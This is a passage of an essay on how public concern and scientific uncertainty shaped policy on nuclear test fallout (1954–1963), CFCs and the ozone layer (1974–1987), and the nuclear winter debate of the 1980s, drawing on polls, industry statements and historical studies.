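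In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He judged that it had worked in the courts and in politics but was rapidly failing with the public, and that people needed better alternatives to believe in. He proposed two, including Fisher's hypothesis that smokers are constitutionally different from other people. Cornfield had already worked out in 1959 what that hypothesis would require. Panzer's assessment fits the record fairly well. The campaign probably slowed the spread of the belief that smoking causes lung cancer somewhat, and it did more to weaken the laws and win the lawsuits. No individual smoker collected damages from an American cigarette company until 2001.

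## Radioactive fallout, 1954–1963: public concern during an open dispute among scientists

On 1 March 1954, eight weeks after the tobacco companies published their Frank Statement, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test began a dispute in which a government, rather than an industry, had something to protect. Bravo's designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis from May 1954, which found that such a bomb could make some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. Ash from Bravo fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and one of them died that September.

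The ash was fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. Some of it lands nearby within hours, and the rest drifts around the world and comes down over years. Scientists agreed that heavy fallout could kill, but they disagreed about whether the far smaller doses reaching people thousands of miles from any test caused cancer or damaged the genes people pass on to their children.

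### Why the data could not settle it

The evidence of harm came from large doses, such as those received by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and by patients treated with X-rays. Scientists had to extrapolate from these to estimate the effect of a tiny dose, and there were two main ways to do this. Some assumed a linear relationship, in which half the dose does half the harm and no dose is entirely safe, while others assumed a threshold below which a dose does no significant harm.

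Most geneticists took the linear view of inherited damage, and in 1956 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended it. Cancer was more disputed. In May 1957 Edward Lewis, a Caltech geneticist, argued in Science that the data on leukaemia gave no good reason to assume a threshold. His colleague Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, used Lewis's risk estimate to calculate how many people the tests would kill.

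If the linear view is right, the expected number of deaths is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average dose and the risk per unit of dose. Suppose, for illustration, that fallout raised everyone's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by one in 100,000. Few people would change their habits over a risk that small. But the world had about three billion people in 1960, so that risk would mean 30,000 deaths. If there was a threshold and the doses were below it, fallout would cause no deaths.

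Counting deaths could not show which answer was right. The American share of those 30,000 would be 1,800, but roughly 30 million of the country's 180 million people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could change that total by about 5,000 in either direction. Doll and Hill had been able to compare smokers with non-smokers, whose risk of lung cancer was many times lower. Fallout reached everybody, so there was no unexposed group, and the effect would have been too small to detect even with one.

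Even people who accepted the same estimate could make it sound alarming or trivial. Pauling calculated that one 50-megaton bomb, the size of the largest Soviet test, would lead to 40,000 babies born with physical defects over the next few generations and 400,000 defective or stillborn babies over the next 6,000 years. Time's *The Atom* pointed out that the second figure was slightly more than one a week. With more than 100 million births a year worldwide, that is less than one birth in a million. In a television discussion from the late 1950s, preserved by Boston's WGBH, the moderator held up two Pittsburgh newspapers with the same story about a government report. One headline said the report called the effect of the tests small, and the other read "Radioactive carbon to kill 172 children a year".

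The guests on that programme disagreed mainly about what risks a government may impose. Earl Ubell, science editor of the New York Herald Tribune, said the country already accepted about a hundred accidental deaths a year in order to keep an army, and was making a similar decision about bomb tests, though perhaps not openly. The physicist Stanley Livingston replied that fallout also landed on people in other countries, who had no part in the decision. He thought newspapers had overemphasized scientists' early disagreements about the numbers, many of which were soon resolved, and had missed the political disagreement behind them.

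### Reassurance, petitions and baby teeth

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for making and testing the weapons and also for telling Americans whether the tests were safe. Almost a year after Bravo, AEC chairman Strauss (1955) published an official account of the fallout and its possible genetic effects. The AEC denied that the tests were harming anyone's health and attacked its critics. According to Burr and Montford, however, its internal studies raised questions about fallout in the food supply.

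The AEC fits the idea of manufactured doubt less neatly than the tobacco companies, which had kept similar secrets. Lewis Strauss and senior military officials believed that the country needed the tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. *Better dead than red, or not?* describes an agency that gradually put public health second to the demands of the Cold War, which is a different failing from hiding a known danger to protect sales. The AEC could also cite real scientific uncertainty. Under public pressure, the government agreed in 1955 to national and international studies of fallout, and the National Academy's panel went against the AEC by rejecting the threshold model that official safety standards had long relied on.

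Critics of testing took their disagreement with the government to the public. In 1957 Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and in January 1958 he delivered it to the United Nations with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, many of whom worked in unrelated fields. A month later, on San Francisco television, he debated Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb who wanted testing to continue. The two men were still arguing in 1962, when a magazine article by Teller and Allen Brown carried a subheading suggesting that fallout might be slightly harmful or "slightly beneficial". Pauling replied in *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"* that this was contrary to fact, citing the agreement of geneticists. Others attacked Pauling's loyalty. Time called him a "longtime supporter of Communist-line fronts" in an article about the National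 Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the largest of the groups campaigning against the tests.

The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other St. Louis residents, decided to measure people's exposure themselves. They were worried about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that behaves chemically like calcium. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. According to the committee's booklet for the public, *Baby Tooth Survey*, about half of the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk. From December 1958 the committee asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Dentists, schools, churches and scout groups helped, and Washington University in St. Louis puts the collection at almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970.

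The baby tooth survey showed parents that fallout was getting into children's bodies, though it could not show that strontium-90 had made any child ill. Both Pauling and Teller could accept this finding, and it made a remote danger feel immediate. The best-known result is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand long-term radiation effects*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, says that the findings were shared with President Kennedy and the Senate and led to the test ban treaty of 1963.

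The result for children born in 1963 cannot have done so, because children start losing their baby teeth at about six and nobody could have collected those teeth until the end of the decade. Earlier results did reach Washington. Kennedy telephoned Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, in 1962, as her son recalls, and her husband presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. By the time of the Senate presentation, the negotiators had already agreed on the text.

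### What the polls found

In March 1955, a year after Bravo, 17% of Americans could tell pollsters what fallout was, and by November 1961, 56% could. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis that drew on 61 polls about testing, Graham (1989) calls this the largest rise in knowledge on any nuclear issue. Many people's knowledge was still shallow, however. Ubell cited surveys from the late 1950s in which a third of Americans had never heard of fallout and only about 12% understood the basics of the science.

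The political scientist Eugene Rosi published the standard study of these polls in 1965. He reported that 77% of Americans in late 1959 wanted to continue the pause in testing that the United States and the Soviet Union had begun a year earlier. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, quotes this figure as a sign of the campaigners' success. But other polls found large majorities in favour of testing, and the answers changed with events.

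| Date | What pollsters asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954, after Bravo | Going ahead with planned American hydrogen bomb tests | 71% in favour |
| March 1955 | Continuing American hydrogen bomb tests | 80% in favour |
| Late 1959, during the pause | Extending the agreement with the Soviet Union not to test | 77% in favour |
| March 1960, Minnesota only | Starting American tests again that year | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
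| September 1961, Minnesota only, after Soviet tests resumed | The American decision to resume testing | 89% in favour |

Rosi thought public opinion on testing was volatile. Graham disagrees, and argues that pollsters were asking two different questions. Most Americans opposed stopping US tests while the Soviet Union continued, but most supported an agreement for both countries to stop. In March 1955, pollsters asked the 80% who wanted to continue testing whether they would like all countries to sign an agreement to stop, and 62% of them, or about half of all respondents, said yes. Adding the 15% who wanted to stop anyway brings support for an agreement to about 65%.

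This explains much of the apparent inconsistency, including the 77%, since that question mentioned an agreement with the Soviet Union. But the two Minnesota polls both asked about American tests, and opinion there still reversed in eighteen months. Graham points out that most people already supported new American tests earlier in 1961, when the treaty talks were making no progress, and that support became almost unanimous after the Soviet Union started testing again.

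Worry about fallout affected opinion on testing less than campaigners hoped. In 1957, 52% of Americans thought fallout from the tests was a real danger, yet most still wanted the tests to continue. In polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. Even fewer saw testing as the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked about this four times in 1959, between 1% and 3% named nuclear testing. By contrast, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, that same year, according to Boyer.

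### How the treaty came about

In June 1954, at the height of the anger over Bravo, President Eisenhower reaffirmed his opposition to a test ban, and serious talks with the Soviet Union began only in 1958. This timing does not fit very well with the usual account that the public became alarmed about fallout and governments responded. The Nuclear Museum, for example, quotes a textbook that calls the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern".

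Public concern changed some policies sooner. After Bravo, Eisenhower promised not to build larger hydrogen bombs, and in 1959 he moved the supervision of radiation safety from the AEC to a new council. Public concern was less useful in elections. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, campaigned on ending large hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower presented this as a unilateral concession to the Soviet Union, and opinion on testing divided sharply by party until about six months after the vote. Graham blames Stevenson for talking about fallout instead of stressing a mutual agreement, although pollsters in October 1956 described his proposal as conditional on the Soviet Union and Britain stopping too.

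By 1958, American engineers had shown that they could test bombs underground, Strauss had left the AEC, and the president's new science advisers thought a ban could be verified. In March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put the United States in an awkward position abroad. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Graham's polls measured American opinion, but some of the strongest objections to fallout came from countries such as Japan and India. Fallout therefore probably mattered more to the decision than the polls suggest.

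The talks then stalled over a different scientific dispute, about whether instruments could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958, a conference of experts in Geneva had concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect most underground tests of five kilotons or more. A few months later, the Americans announced that new data made the task look much harder. As Burr and Montford explain, the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that the mistake went uncorrected for years. The Americans therefore demanded inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected would be used for spying. By early 1963 he would accept two or three a year, while Kennedy wanted eight to ten and might have settled for five or six.

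The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* counts a record 178 tests in 1962. That October, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both leaders keener to reduce tensions. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to having a bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* adds that Khrushchev was ready to give up atmospheric tests once his scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons underground.

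In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, so a proposal was ready when the political mood changed, as Kingdon's account of policy windows requires. Such a ban needed no inspectors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators in Moscow finished in twelve days. The treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It stopped the tests that spread most of the fallout, but the negotiators had left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on how to police them.

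Public opinion did more to get the treaty through the Senate. In a private count that spring, a ban on all tests had fallen ten votes short of ratification. Once polls showed strong support for the limited treaty, senators who usually opposed Kennedy on such matters saw little to gain from fighting it, and the treaty passed 80 to 19. Years of campaigning about fallout had helped make ending these tests popular, even if most supporters gave other reasons.

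### After the tests went underground

Strontium-90 in children's teeth fell sharply after the treaty, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. In 2001 a government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, or roughly one for every 15,000 people living there at the time. Researchers estimated these deaths from doses and risk models because nobody could identify them in death records, and scientists still argue about the effects of low doses. The critics were probably right that the tests were killing people, but governments signed the treaty without proof of it.

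Public interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply as the fallout problem receded. The share of Americans naming war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. This looks like the decline in Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that governments had largely solved the fallout problem and left the larger problem of nuclear weapons alone. The arms race plainly had not ended. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, although the long pause in testing lowered the earlier total.

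Boyer gives several reasons why people stopped worrying. The treaty looked like progress, and relations between the two governments had improved. Officials promoted nuclear power as a peaceful use of the atom, and nuclear strategy became too technical for most outsiders to follow. Above all, testing became much less visible. Atmospheric tests had produced mushroom clouds, radioactive rain and warnings about milk, while underground tests gave television almost nothing to show. Public attention to nuclear weapons stayed low until the end of the 1970s, by which time both countries had far more accurate missiles.

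## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974–1987: rules adopted before the proof

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, argued in Nature that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and cans of deodorant would destroy part of the ozone layer. The small amount of ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production, before anyone had proved that CFCs were harming the ozone layer.

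### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are cheap, non-toxic and react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability lets them reach the stratosphere intact. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They slowly drift up to between about 20 and 40 kilometres, where they meet ultraviolet light of a kind that never reaches the ground. This light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free again:

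Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks into the lower atmosphere.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years on average. If everyone stopped releasing them, roughly 30% to 70% of the gas would therefore still be there fifty years later. Because CFCs take time to rise to the stratosphere, any ozone loss large enough to notice would keep growing for a while even if emissions stopped.

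In 1974 nobody had observed ozone loss from CFCs. The argument rested on laboratory measurements and on calculations that used figures scientists knew only roughly, such as how fast air mixes upwards. Molina and Rowland also considered only reactions between gases. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on the surfaces of particles, a gap that later proved important.

### Estimates that rose and then fell

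The US National Academy of Sciences made four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that the second was double the first. The next two, listed in *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, were much lower.

| Year of the Academy's report | Eventual loss of ozone |
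|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, most likely 6–7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed as chemists improved their data and models. But anyone following the news would have seen the estimated danger double in three years and then shrink by more than three-quarters in five. In 1984 James Lovelock, the British scientist who had first detected CFCs in the air, doubted that politicians would have legislated against them in 1975 if they had known what chemists had learned since.

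Measurements from the 1970s did not show a decline in ozone. A review in the archive of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gives three research groups' estimates of the change in total ozone between 1970 and 1979. All three found a slight rise, between 0.8% and 1.7%, but the margins of error were about as large as the rise itself, so the figures could not rule out a small decline.

### Spray cans and skin cancer

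The ozone layer first became a political issue because some scientists thought the exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage it. Experts met in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971 and failed to agree. John Ehrlichman, President Nixon's domestic adviser, reportedly said that if the scientists couldn't agree, the White House would ignore all of them. The Senate stopped the American airliner that May anyway, largely because it looked unlikely to make money.

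Expert disagreement was just as obvious in the CFC dispute, but the product was much more familiar. Annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. People could give them up easily, since pumps, sticks and other propellants did the same job. American regulators saw sprays as a frivolous and dispensable use of CFCs, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a summary of a chapter by the policy scholar Edward Parson.

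Rabin observed in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the theory caused real concern only when people connected it with research on how ultraviolet radiation harms living things. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave a rule of thumb that each 1% loss of ozone lets through about 2% more ultraviolet radiation. It also cited a 1982 Academy estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. Most people had seen or feared skin cancer, and many had spray cans at home that might contribute to it.

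Companies and shoppers moved before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. A month later the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, was refused federal action by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which said the evidence was insufficient. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that other consumer companies followed Johnson Wax, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. They attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure but give no purchase figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from shoppers and how much from companies anticipating what shoppers would do.

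In its first report, published in September 1976, the Academy supported the theory and said that regulation would almost certainly be necessary at some point, but did not recommend an immediate ban. The New York Times headline said that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while the Washington Post headline on the same day said that they opposed a ban. Within weeks two federal agencies proposed a phase-out, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark took similar steps.

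British officials had much the same science and decided to wait. The chairman of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution said that ten more years of production would at worst expose people to as much extra ultraviolet radiation as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. That comparison may well have been fair for the ten years, but it left out the damage that CFCs already in the air would do for decades afterward.

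### The case for waiting

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and had roughly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 one of its vice presidents told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies. The company asked for a delay of two or three years while researchers, partly funded by the industry, reduced the uncertainty. It also warned about the cost, saying that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

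DuPont combined these arguments with a promise, made in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study from Greenpeace, sets this beside a trade magazine's report two weeks later in which the company's chairman called the theory "utter nonsense". The two statements show how little the promise committed DuPont to, since the company would decide which evidence was reputable. Still, atmospheric scientists could in principle meet DuPont's condition, whereas the tobacco companies had asked for a kind of proof that nobody could supply.

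There was also a respectable argument for delay. DuPont later said it had expected ozone loss to be gradual and answers to come fairly soon, so a few years of research would do no harm. Resources' *The chlorofluorocarbon problem*, written after the aerosol ban, accepted that scientists could learn a good deal if emissions continued. But the damage might become nearly irreversible at some point, and nobody knew where that point was. The long life of CFCs meant that a mistaken delay would be hard to undo, which weakened the case for waiting.

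Industry also had the advantage of knowing far more than its critics about how to replace CFCs. Two studies in 1979, by the Rand Corporation and an Academy committee, relied heavily on information from companies. Parson writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Rand estimated the largest cut the United States could make at any price at 25%, and the committee estimated it at 50%. Environmentalists had no way to show that these figures were too low.

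In October 1980, shortly before the presidential election, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze CFC production and extend regulation beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organise producers and the companies that bought from them into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the plan. Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance was hardly needed by then, because the public had already lost interest.

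### What remained when attention fell

The aerosol ban had removed the most visible part of the problem, and many Americans probably assumed it had solved the rest. Ronald Reagan's first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, called the theory highly controversial and wanted more data before acting. The Academy's lower estimate of 1982 helped members of Congress who opposed regulation. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, reports that the New York Times ran about 20 stories on ozone in 1982, and that ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than that in every other year from 1977 to 1985. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Meanwhile, sales of CFCs for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam grew, and by the mid-1980s they had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

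The earlier alarm had led Congress to draft bills in 1975, which it passed as part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 (Pielke and Betsill, 1997, *Policy for science for policy*). The law required the EPA to regulate anything affecting the ozone layer that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", even without proof that ozone was disappearing. When the EPA acknowledged the danger of CFCs in its 1980 proposal, it arguably put itself under a legal duty to act.

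Two members of Congress tried to delete the requirement and failed. Gorsuch's successors considered withdrawing the 1980 proposal, but they would have had to defend that decision in court with evidence that CFCs would not endanger anyone. The uncertainty that had helped DuPont argue against new rules now made an existing rule hard to remove. The NRDC sued in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over the EPA early the next year, agreed to negotiate, and in the settlement the agency promised to do more research on regulation and to support an international agreement. Pielke and Betsill stress that Thomas made his choice before anyone outside a small group of scientists had heard of an ozone hole.

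### From the hole to the treaty

International talks had produced little since they began in 1981. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted better evidence before agreeing to limits.

Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that about 40% of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. The finding stunned atmospheric chemists, according to the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*. Their models had predicted only a slow, slight thinning around the world. American satellites had been passing over Antarctica since 1979, but their software had set aside readings far outside the expected range. When scientists reprocessed the data, they found the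 same loss, which looked like a hole on coloured maps.

The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event because it hurt nobody and appeared where almost nobody lives. It also deepened the scientific disagreement for a time. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, some thought winds were moving ozone-poor air into the region, and others suspected the solar cycle. Campaigners pressed their case before the researchers agreed. David Doniger of the NRDC warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one.

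In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, supported international limits. DuPont still described the uncertainties as large and denied any immediate danger, but it now drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty. It expected the questions to take decades to answer, production was rising again, and every model predicted serious losses if rapid growth continued. Since scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, DuPont thought it prudent to limit emissions in the meantime, which was much the same argument its critics had been making for ten years.

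Negotiations resumed that December, with the United States proposing cuts of 95%. By April, pressure from senior officials in Washington had brought the proposal down to 50%. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required developed countries to freeze production at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of those levels by 1994 and 50% by 1999. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

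While diplomats were finishing the Montreal Protocol, aircraft were flying into the ozone hole from southern Chile. Scientists announced the results less than a month after the agreement. Ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, as expected if chlorine was destroying it. Reactions on the icy particles of polar clouds completed the explanation, because they turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone very quickly. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists confirmed the link and also reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Within about a week, DuPont called for a complete phase-out of CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

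The treaty therefore did not depend on knowing what had caused the hole. As late as December 1987, the EPA drafted its rules to implement the Protocol on the assumption that CFCs had nothing to do with the hole. Scientists agreed by then that CFCs could seriously damage the ozone layer in the long run, and Peter Morrisette, in Resources' *Negotiating agreements on global change*, considers this consensus essential. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the broader lesson many people have drawn from the case, that governments act once scientists agree.

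### Why it succeeded

Morrisette also credits economical substitutes. Parson rejects the common belief that the companies already had them ready. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), he argues that the advances that showed the alternatives were viable came after the decision to halve production, and because of it. Pielke replies that DuPont had identified the leading replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The post also includes a letter from an anonymous former lobbyist for the car-repair trade, who recalls that his industry knew before the Senate voted on the treaty that it could manage with more expensive and slightly worse coolants.

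The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because having candidate substitutes made the treaty much easier to sign, and the treaty was probably needed to get them out of the laboratory. DuPont knew of promising compounds in 1986, but said it would need about five years for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. It expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. Buyers could afford the difference, since the coolant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

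High prices were part of the attraction for DuPont. Its main CFCs had earned little since the aerosol ban, and fewer than half a dozen large companies had the skill to make the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that regulation offered these producers a more profitable market, and that a worldwide treaty protected DuPont from European rivals who were still selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont executives insisted they had followed the science and had not discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Even if self-interest explains most of the change in position, the small number of producers does not explain its timing, because the industry was just as concentrated in 1975 and 1980, when it fought regulation. By 1986, however, the Alliance's director and DuPont's environmental manager believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them.

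Public concern is the most disputed explanation. Morrisette thinks the ozone hole "galvanized world opinion". Pielke cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. The poll is good evidence that the treaty could pass without ozone being a top priority. But it is weak evidence about the mid-1970s, when worry about spray cans helped produce both the aerosol ban and the law the NRDC later used in court. Much of the effect of public concern on the negotiators seems to have come through that law, ten years later.

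The 50% cut alone would not have saved the ozone layer. Parson gives most of the credit to the regular reviews that followed under the Protocol. The Protocol's technology panel brought together engineers from the companies that used CFCs. These companies now had to find replacements anyway, and their engineers knew enough to catch one another's exaggerations. They repeatedly reported that faster cuts were possible, and were usually right. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in developed countries by 2000, and within 15 years of the original treaty the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the layer as recovering, though recovery will take decades more because of the CFCs already in the air.

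## Nuclear winter, 1983–1986: a scientific warning that lost public attention

In the autumn of 1983, when the ozone layer was getting little news coverage, five American scientists warned that a nuclear war could freeze much of the northern hemisphere. Nobody could test this warning without fighting a nuclear war, whereas researchers could measure strontium-90 in teeth and ozone over Antarctica.

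In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke from a nuclear war to a large volcanic eruption. According to the American Institute of Physics's history of the subject, the panel thought the effects would probably stay within the climate's normal variation. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests could produce enough smoke to darken the sky at noon, but they did not calculate the effect on temperatures.

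### What the paper claimed

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made that calculation in *Nuclear winter*, which Science published on 23 December 1983. The paper soon became known as TTAPS, after their initials. The five had previously studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars, according to Physics Today, and they adapted the models they had used for volcanoes.

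The argument starts with burning buildings, oil and plastics, which give off black soot. The heat of a large fire carries some of it too high for rain to wash it out quickly. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground below dark and cold. In the main TTAPS scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, smoke and dust circled the earth within one to two weeks. Land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to about −20°C after a month.

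In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) set out the assumptions behind the smoke estimate. In the main scenario, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 1.1% of what burns becomes smoke. A further 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, with 15 kilograms per square metre and 3.6% becoming smoke. This gives about 13 million tonnes of smoke from the inner cities and 124 million from the suburbs. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects, very roughly, at 100 million tonnes. Halving the suburban smoke fraction would therefore have cut the total from about 137 million tonnes to about 75 million, which is below the threshold.

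His most startling claim was that 100 megatons, less than 1% of the superpowers' arsenals, could cause months of frost if the bombs fell on 100 city centres. But for that scenario he assumed that 3.3% of the burned material became smoke, three times the figure for inner cities in the main scenario.

The model was also one-dimensional, so smoke could move up and down in it but not sideways. Sagan said so, and cited preliminary estimates that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from a drop of 40°C to one of 30°C. He left this correction out to allow "a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that could have kept the smoke in the air longer.

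### Parade before Science

Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell and, thanks to his television series Cosmos, probably the best-known scientist in America. In April 1983 almost 100 scientists examined the results at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The journal Science had accepted the paper, but Sagan announced the findings in the popular media first, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes. His article appeared on 30 October in Parade, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, and a two-day conference in Washington opened the next day.

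The organisers had hired a public relations firm, whose publicist thought the timing was lucky. American troops had just invaded Grenada, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes him as saying that reporters there "quickly ran out of news" because of restrictions on coverage and came home needing another subject. Three weeks later ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to an audience of about 100 million. Sagan told viewers about nuclear winter in the studio discussion that followed.

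The campaign brought the idea to far more people than a paper in Science could have reached. The phrase "nuclear winter" caught on almost at once, according to Resources for the Future's *Thoughts on nuclear winter*, and Congress held hearings. But other scientists had to wait nearly eight weeks after the Parade article to read the published paper, which left the details to a longer work still "in preparation". A draft had circulated privately among specialists since March, but everyone else had to take the result on trust.

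Sagan also gave his critics material. He opened his Foreign Affairs essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and went on to call for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size. Readers therefore met the climate calculation together with a demand for near-disarmament, which gave anyone who disliked that demand a reason to look for faults in the calculation.

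### A milder winter

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists the main faults that critics found in TTAPS: it used a one-dimensional model, ignored climate feedbacks, and dealt crudely with how rain removes smoke. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, instead used a three-dimensional model, in which winds spread the smoke unevenly and air from the slowly cooling oceans warms the land.

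*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in Foreign Affairs that summer, reported much less cooling than the original hypothesis had predicted. It said the hypothesis's "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". People began to speak of a nuclear autumn.

This was an ordinary scientific correction, and Sagan had asked for three-dimensional calculations. Much of the danger remained. Schneider had told a meeting that February that July temperatures in the American Midwest might be in the fifties Fahrenheit or higher after a severe war. An average of 55°F would be about 11°C below normal in Iowa, slightly less than the drop of 12°C to 15°C that Sagan had written in his essay would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn.

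### Can honest and political doubt be told apart?

Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, took Schneider's figure as proof that the theory was dead. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), published in the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that the worst effects had shrunk to "warmer temperatures than the cool months in Palm Beach". The comparison sounds reassuring only because it leaves out the time of year.

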